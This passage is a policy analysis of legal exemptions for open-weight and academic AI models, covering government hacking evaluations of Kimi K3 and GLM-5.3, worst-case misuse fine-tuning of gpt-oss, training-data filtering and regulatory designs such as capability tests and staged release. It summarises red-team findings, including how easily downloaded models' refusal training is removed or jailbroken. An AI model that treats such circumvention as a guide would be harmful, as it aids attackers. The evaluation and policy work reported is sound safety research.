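No study appears to have counted the models that developers delayed or withheld because of a law, or compared open releases before and after an exemption took effect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to rely on figures for open-source software and open science. Nagle and Yue estimated savings but left out fine-tuned models and the ideas that other developers take from open models, which they think could be worth more.

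The EU could provide better evidence. Since August 2025, its rules have placed few duties on open models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP and the full set on those above that threshold. Researchers could look for developers who keep their training compute below the threshold or keep larger models closed. However, few companies train open models of that size, and many do not publish their compute figures.

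## Whether exemptions weaken controls on catastrophic risk

Critics who call the exemption for open weights a loophole reason in four steps:

1. Some open models can help people cause catastrophic harm, or soon will.
2. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public.
4. An exemption therefore removes the check before the kind of release that is hardest to correct.

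Few people dispute the third step, because neither developers nor governments can recall copies on other people's machines. The first two depend on what open models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The fourth assumes that a check would otherwise have taken place and found the danger in time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, and GPT-5.5, which scored 158. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models in the data, scored 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159.

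Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test open models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. Later evaluations estimated the lag in months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June 2026. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3.

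| Open model | Evaluator | What the tests measured | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
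| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap depends a good deal on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests, or accidentally train on their questions. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78 percent.

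It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. In hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so a lag of four to seven months is shorter. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, shows an overall lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch's latest estimate is a month longer.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

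Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the company's own selection of 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Kimi K3 did less well in the joint UK and US government tests of its hacking skills, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

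The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. However, the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

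The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Members of the public face those safeguards when they ask for an attack, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone with bad intentions, the practical gap between the models is therefore smaller than the measured gap.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop attack code more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least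 once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The first step of the argument therefore holds for serious hacking. But the tests do not show that open models can cause a catastrophe on the scale the frontier laws address, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The public evidence on biological weapons is even more limited. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

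### Safeguards after download

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI considers this training often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Many attackers would not need to alter the model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without a stated malicious purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the previous version also suggest that the safeguards are easy to get around.

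Developers have two main responses. They can assume that someone will strip the safeguards, and test what the model could do without them. Or they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

**Worst-case testing.** OpenAI took the first approach before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and then made it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security contests that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

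The altered version of gpt-oss still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss only slightly raised the best performance available from open models. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it decided to publish the model.

The test is much more informative than counting refusals because it measures the model a capable attacker could produce. It cannot account for training methods or tools that attackers acquire later, and OpenAI ran the experiment on a model it wanted to release, though it asked outside experts to review the method. A pass is also weak evidence about the next model. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, as a precaution, treated its reasoning version as "High" for biology. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher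 than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If Kimi's biological skills kept pace, an open developer applying OpenAI's standard might have had to keep such a model closed.

**Filtering the training data.** O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that could help with biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering increased the compute used by less than 1 percent.

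The filtered models did far worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. Researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

An attack of that size is still small, since

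(5.5 × 10^11) ÷ (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1,800,

which means that the attackers used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. A government or a well-funded group could spend much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for example through a search tool, so a user who already has the right documents may lose little. The models were small, too, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

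Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking. Finding a flaw in a browser takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so a developer who filtered out that knowledge would end up with a model that is worse at programming. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where open models are also closest to doing serious damage.

### Harm beyond what already exists

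An open model adds less risk if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models and older tools such as search engines. They say an assessment should establish the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the existing defences, the added risk, how easily new defences could deal with it, and the uncertainties. They found that most of the earlier research they assessed on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse did not provide enough evidence to measure the added risk.

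An October 2026 experiment from Epoch AI provides some of the missing evidence. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before users receive the update, so anyone can study a fix to learn what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would only require a victim to click a link.

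| Question in the framework | Answer for the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals attack browsers that have not yet received a fix |
| Risk without open models | Skilled people can already study fixes and write attacks |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates, which close the gap once they ship |
| Added risk | Attacks for about $1,000 each, with no company able to refuse the request |
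| New defences | Shipping fixes sooner, or publishing them later |
| Main uncertainty | How many criminals would use the model, and how often victims would click |

The added risk here is limited, because a shorter delay would remove much of it. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be different, because no software update can protect people from a disease.

The framework has a weakness when regulators use it to judge one release at a time. Each new open model raises the level of help already available, so the next developer can show that its own model adds only a little. These small increases could add up to a large increase in risk that no single release caused. A fixed capability limit, like OpenAI's comparison with its "High" level, avoids this problem.

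The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report resulted from the consultation in which CCIA and the Center for AI Policy had taken opposite sides. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set indicators of danger, and restrict access if the comparison warranted it.

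The report answered an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it no longer guides policy. Part of the monitoring exists anyway. According to NIST, which houses CAISI, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The later stages are missing, because no public rule ties a CAISI result to any restriction. The report's conclusion about the evidence is also out of date, even if its method is sound, because the strongest open models of July 2024, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were far weaker than those CAISI tests now.

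The best experiment on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Over the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

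This is good evidence against the claim that the models of that summer let almost anyone do advanced laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most striking difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with a model and 55 percent without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. With the tasks pooled, a model raised the chance of success by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean a lower chance of success, to 2.62.

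The 2025 result also may not hold for newer models. Two leading closed models of mid-2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score about 147 on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, had reached 152. The index does not measure help at a laboratory bench, so a trial with newer models might produce the same result, but nobody can infer that from the 2025 trial. The trial also did not include people with some training in biology, who start with the manual skills that most of the novices lacked.

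### What the exemptions remove

The fourth step assumes that an open model would have faced a safety check without the exemption. This is true of the White House review, which would test closed models with leading hacking skills but exclude open ones. However, officials can only ask a developer to delay a release, so removing the exclusion would give them information but no power to stop one.

The EU's open-source exemption does not lift the safety duties on models with systemic risk. Europe's controls still have a gap, because many strong open models fall below the compute threshold for those duties, according to estimates from Epoch AI.

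| Open model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |

The EU does not presume that any of these models poses systemic risk, so OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss went beyond what the Act automatically required. A closed model of the same size would have had no safety duties either, so removing the open-source exemption would add documentation requirements but not safety duties.

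Kimi K3 shows how far the American thresholds are from the open models now causing concern. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular found it particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The number of training tokens that would bring it to each line is

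10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion, for the EU, and

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14, or 160 trillion, for California, New York and the FRONTIER Act.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, so Kimi K3 may well be above the European threshold. It is very probably below the American ones, unless Moonshot used an unusual amount of computing power in the later stages of training. If it is below them, an American company could publish a model with the same design and skills without owing a transparency report under any of these laws. This would be because of the size threshold, which would equally benefit a company that kept such a model closed.

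### Defenders, thieves and foreign publishers

Developers of open models answer that defenders need strong models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a criminal group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

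Both are right, but about different defenders. A technology company can use a new model immediately, and it benefits from one it can run privately and adapt. Organisations that are slow to update their systems benefit more from having extra time. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model, as Fasano and colleagues report. In August, Z.ai similarly limited GLM-5.3 to chosen security partners. An open developer can therefore give defenders a head start, but that head start ends permanently when it releases the weights.

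Closed models are not necessarily safe either. Closed models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use them as freely as published ones. These are good reasons to apply safety rules to closed developers, including protection against theft, but they do not show that open release is equally safe. OpenAI could stop its own models once it knew what they were doing, and a theft usually gives fewer people the weights than a public download does.

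Evidence of actual misuse is still scarce. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this finding is limited evidence about open weights.

The reply about foreign publishers is harder to answer. All the models in this section's first table, and Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for an American review. A stricter American rule would bind only American developers, and only within the constitutional limits on restricting publication. People in the United States could still download models from abroad.

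This objection is strongest while Chinese developers lead in open weights. If an American company published a model well ahead of theirs, a US review would cover the release that added the most risk. The EU's law applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including foreign ones, but is hard to enforce abroad. China's proposed export controls would also give Beijing notice of an open release by a Chinese company. A national rule can delay a danger, and defenders could use that time, but it cannot stop a capability from spreading once developers elsewhere are willing to publish it.

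### Whether academic exemptions carry the same risk

Universities can afford far less computing power than the leading companies. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scaled up from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a run of that size takes

(5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.8 × 10^25) × 30.8 million ≈ 405 million chip-hours,

or about $810 million at $2 an hour. That is nine times the $90 million in capital grants that New York gave Empire AI for all the universities in its consortium.

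A large academic project could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2. At the same rates, its 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.8 million, and a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in under five months. Staff, data and failed experiments would add substantially to the cost. But since anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3.2, a university that matched it would add little risk. For general language models, exempting universities therefore leaves a much smaller gap in controls than exempting all open weights, at least until academics get far larger clusters.

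Specialised biology is the main exception. In 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute and its university partners published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under every threshold for frontier models. Its developers chose to leave out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants because they saw the danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. No current state law has a similar threshold, so what academics publish in this field depends largely on their own judgement and their funders' conditions.

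Fine-tuning gives a university another way to create a dangerous model on a small budget. Researchers who study how safeguards fail sometimes have to remove them, and the altered model can be as capable as the strongest open models. The experiment adds little risk if the laboratory protects the weights. Publishing the weights saves other people the work of altering the model. This matters less when the researchers have only removed refusals, which many people can do, than when experts have retrained the model on dangerous biology.

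The same freedom allows research that makes open release safer. *Deep Ignorance* required training models with and without dangerous knowledge and then attacking both, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. Requiring a permit for every such experiment would slow the search for safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. A research exemption that ends at publication, like Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, allows that work without exempting the release of a model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

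## Designs between full coverage and full exemption

An exemption for all open weights would include the most dangerous models, but a law with no exemptions would delay models that pose little risk. Lawmakers can avoid both results by changing when an exemption ends, how a developer releases a model, or what a researcher has to show in advance. Most of these designs are still proposals, but the Chinese developer Z.ai has tried staged release, and the United States has long licensed researchers who run reactors or study controlled drugs.

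### Ending the exemption at a capability test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry body that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of origin. Other models, including those of startups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market.

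Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows why a capability test may work better than a compute threshold. According to TechNode (2026), the company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the improvement to post-training, the training that follows the main run. If post-training used little compute compared with the main run, a compute threshold would have treated the two models alike, although GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking.

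The leading American laboratories broadly support the idea. Anthropic wants tests to determine whether open models carry more risk, instead of having lawmakers decide in advance. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives OpenAI's position that federal duties should depend on capability and spare researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". But the companies disagree about what should happen when a model fails. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the first day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint cannot block deployment. For open weights this matters more than any other detail, because without the power to block a release, the government would only get a warning shortly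 before everyone could download the model.

A capability test also cannot be run until the model exists, so it cannot determine whether a developer must protect the weights during training. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the usual first measure for finding models that need closer evaluation. A law could require the test for models above a low compute threshold, then assign duties based on the results. It would still need another way to cover cases like GLM-5.3, where a little extra training makes an existing model much more dangerous.

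The choice of benchmarks could also leave dangerous models untested. In Hassabis's plan, tests for biological and cyber risks come only after a model qualifies as frontier-class, so a specialised biology model could be dangerous but score too low on general benchmarks to reach them. A developer could also train a model to score just under the line. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that laboratories can't tune models to questions they already know. Secrecy would also make it harder to aim for a score just under the line.

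Startups and open-source developers would also face a "much steeper climb" through certification than companies with lawyers and security teams, according to Axios. Hassabis would reserve seats on the certification body's board for open-source representatives and get most of its funding from industry. The laboratories would pay for both the body and its tests, according to Fortune (2026). That could spare universities the cost, but it would make the examiners financially dependent on the companies they examine.

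### A threshold that follows the best open model

A second design, based on marginal risk, lets a developer publish a model without review if it is no more dangerous than one that anyone can already download. The January 2025 export rule worked this way for closed weights. Its threshold could "float upwards" as developers published larger models, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

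Tests of open releases should compare the new model with older ones after retraining both for misuse, since attackers can retrain either. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for misuse but tested rivals such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 without retraining them, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The comparison therefore probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

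Tse and colleagues instead base requirements on how an open model compares with the most capable closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those at the same level would undergo standard tests, and those well below it would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

Either yardstick can drift as small increases in risk add up, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose a law lets developers exceed the best open model by 2 points on Epoch AI's capability index without review, and somebody uses the full allowance every two months. After a year the best open model is

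6 × 2 = 12 points

stronger, one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and officials have reviewed none of the releases. A foreign developer could also raise the American threshold overnight by publishing a stronger model. Supporters can fairly answer that the danger would then exist anyway. That answer works for a model that merely matches the foreign one, but it doesn't justify the extra 2 points.

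A fixed ceiling would stop the threshold from rising indefinitely as open models improve. The threshold could follow the best open model up to that ceiling, and every release above it would need a review, whatever other developers had published. Someone would still have to decide where to set the ceiling, which is the same problem a capability test has.

### Closed access first, weights later

Staged release keeps the weights private while a limited group uses and tests the model. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. The developer publishes the weights of green-zone models, whose risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. Yellow-zone models go first to vetted researchers, approved users or customers of a hosted service. The developer suspends the release of red-zone models.

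Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It announced the model, gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and held back the weights for two weeks of further tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia's praise for the release is not independent, because it wrote the zone framework with Z.ai.

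Defenders can use the closed stage to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, about nine each, when it announced GLM-5.3. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix that many. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking.

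The developer also learns how people try to misuse the model, because it can still read their requests. But a month without incident on a hosted service is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since the service has filters and account checks that a downloaded copy lacks. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the model when its release method changes, and to include attacks that alter the weights. Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that its two weeks did not make them durable.

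Z.ai also chose its own partners and decided when the evaluation was complete. A law could require an independent tester and a finding that the weights are safe enough to publish. Without these requirements, staged release is only a delay, and a developer under commercial pressure can shorten it. A company that earns well from the closed stage might also never publish the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* adds an intermediate stage in which only credentialed researchers can download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. This would suit models that are useful to science but too dangerous to release to everyone, but according to the report it needs continuing funding, monitoring and infrastructure. The weights could also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did within weeks under a similar arrangement.

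### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The first three designs govern when a developer may publish. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed using this protection to make the laboratories publish more. To claim it, a laboratory would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

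The three write that developers prefer Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan for the next one. They expect regular American releases to increase price competition among companies that host open models.

Both halves of the bargain have critics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. If companies can already cooperate lawfully, an exemption gives them little reason to publish anything in return.

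*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects to any "precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks". The Manhattan Institute's condition of a risk evaluation meets much of this objection, but a release schedule still puts pressure on the evaluator. If the laboratory keeps its antitrust protection when a model fails the evaluation, failure does it little harm and may even suit a company that would rather not publish. If it loses the protection, both the company and any evaluator it pays have a reason to find the model safe. Letting the laboratory release an older or smaller model instead would ease the problem, though such a model might draw fewer users away from Chinese ones.

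Universities would benefit as users because new models would become available for them to study on a known timetable. The trade would not help a university that wants to publish its own model, since it has no antitrust problem to bargain over.

### A lighter licence for researchers

Under a research licence, researchers are not exempt, but the permission they need is easier to get than a commercial licence. No AI bill in Congress appears to include a research licence. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft came close by letting a laboratory apply for a permit limited to sharing a model with other research groups.

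The Atomic Energy Act directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose on research reactors only the "minimum amount of regulation" needed to protect the public and national security. A university must still submit security and emergency plans and a safety analysis that describes the reactor and the effects of possible accidents. The Commission sets operating limits, inspects the site and licenses the reactor's operators. Within those limits, the university can usually run new experiments without further approval.

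Getting the first permission can be slow. Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a molten-salt research reactor. It received its construction permit in September 2024 and still needed an operating licence. The design was unusual, so the wait may not be typical. A backlog of renewal applications also built up in the 2000s, but it did less harm because a university that applies in time may keep running its reactor while it waits. In December 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission abolished fixed licence terms for most research reactors.

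**Controlled drugs.** Scientists who study Schedule I drugs, the most restricted class, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. They describe the study, how much of the drug they need and how they will store it. Federal health officials then assess their qualifications and the research plan. Once registered, they must keep records, admit inspectors and renew the registration every year.

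Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. These self-reports leave out people who chose an easier subject. Congress responded with a faster route in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. For certain studies, mainly federally funded ones, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after notifying the DEA. The agency has 45 days to register a new applicant or begin proceedings to refuse.

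Under an AI version, officials could ask a laboratory what it plans to train, what the model might be able to do, who will have access and how it will protect the weights. They could then inspect the laboratory and require it to report thefts or unexpected abilities. They could also follow the reactor rules and license the laboratory instead of each model, so that a group testing safeguards on twenty altered models would need only one licence.

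The comparison does not extend to publication. A registered scientist may pass a Schedule I drug only to others legally allowed to have it, and a reactor cannot be published. A licence of this kind could cover training, study and exchange between licensed laboratories, but posting the weights would make them available to everyone the licence was meant to exclude. A university that wants to publish the weights would therefore need a second decision, based on a capability test or a staged release.

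### Protected access to closed models

Researchers who don't publish models may still need to study models made by others. If they try to make a closed model misbehave, they may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and they risk losing their account or being sued. A safe harbour protects such testing if the researcher follows agreed rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers who test AI systems from both legal claims and account suspensions, because a company can use a suspension to end a project without going to court. To keep that protection in a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had followed the rules, which could draw on the norms for reporting software vulnerabilities. Companies can offer this protection without waiting for a law by publishing permission to test, opening a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate.

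For evaluators who work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing the safe harbour into the contract, which would list the protected activities and the circumstances that end the protection. Negotiating these terms makes agreements slower and more expensive, which is a bigger obstacle for a small university group than for a specialist firm. The paper also recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the result.

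A safe harbour does not oblige a developer to give anyone access. The developer could protect the researchers it likes and ignore the rest, unless a law required it to accept qualified applicants. Ordinary access is also too limited for much academic work, such as examining a model's internal workings or continuing its training. *Beyond the Binary* suggests "sandboxes", where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving the raw weights. A well-equipped sandbox could allow some of this work, but the developer would have to build and staff it, and other scientists could repeat an experiment only if the developer gave them access.

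### One university model under three designs

Suppose a university group takes a strong open model with 40 billion active parameters and trains it further on 500 billion tokens to find flaws in software. The result is about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the group wants to publish the weights with a paper. The extra training took

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

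about a thousandth of the threshold in the American frontier laws. At Meta's rate for Llama 3.1 405B, this needs about 97,000 chip-hours and costs $195,000 at $2 an hour.

The table compares a mandatory capability test, a staged release and a research licence. It assumes that the group pays its own costs, that staff time costs $100 an hour, and that retraining the model for misuse to see the worst it can do costs a tenth as much as the original training run.

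| | Capability test | Staged release | Research licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 30 days before publication | Six weeks before publication | 45 days before training, if officials work as fast as the DEA now must |
| Staff time | Two people for 22 working days, $35,000 | Three people for 30 working days, $72,000 | 400 hours in the first year, $40,000 |
| Computing | Worst-case retraining, $20,000 | The same, plus 16 chips to host the model, $52,000 | None beyond the research itself |
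| Total cost | $55,000 | $124,000 | $40,000 |
| What the regulator learns | How dangerous the model can become, on one date | The same, and how early users behave | The group's plans and security before training, then any incidents |
| If the model proves too dangerous | The group may not publish it | Access stays limited to approved users | Only licensed laboratories may share it |

The hours and staffing are guesses, but staged release would still be the most expensive design if they changed moderately, because it is the only one that makes the group run a service. It would cost almost two-thirds of what the group spent on training, which would be a minor expense for a large company. A public computing cluster could host the closed stage for universities, and the regulator could pay for the worst-case test.

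The first two designs need not delay publication much. Machine-learning conferences usually take months to review a paper, so a group could have its model tested during that time and publish the paper and model together. A research licence could cause a more harmful delay if it took as long as some drug registrations have. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so a group that waited a year to start would probably find that someone else had already published a better model.

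The licence is also the only one of the three under which officials learn of the model before it exists, and the only one that doesn't let the group publish it. If the group needed a licence to train and a capability test to publish, it would pay $95,000 and wait 75 days in all, 45 of them before training began. Officials could waive the licence for groups that start from a public model and use little compute, but this group would qualify, and officials would first learn of its hacking model when it applied to publish.
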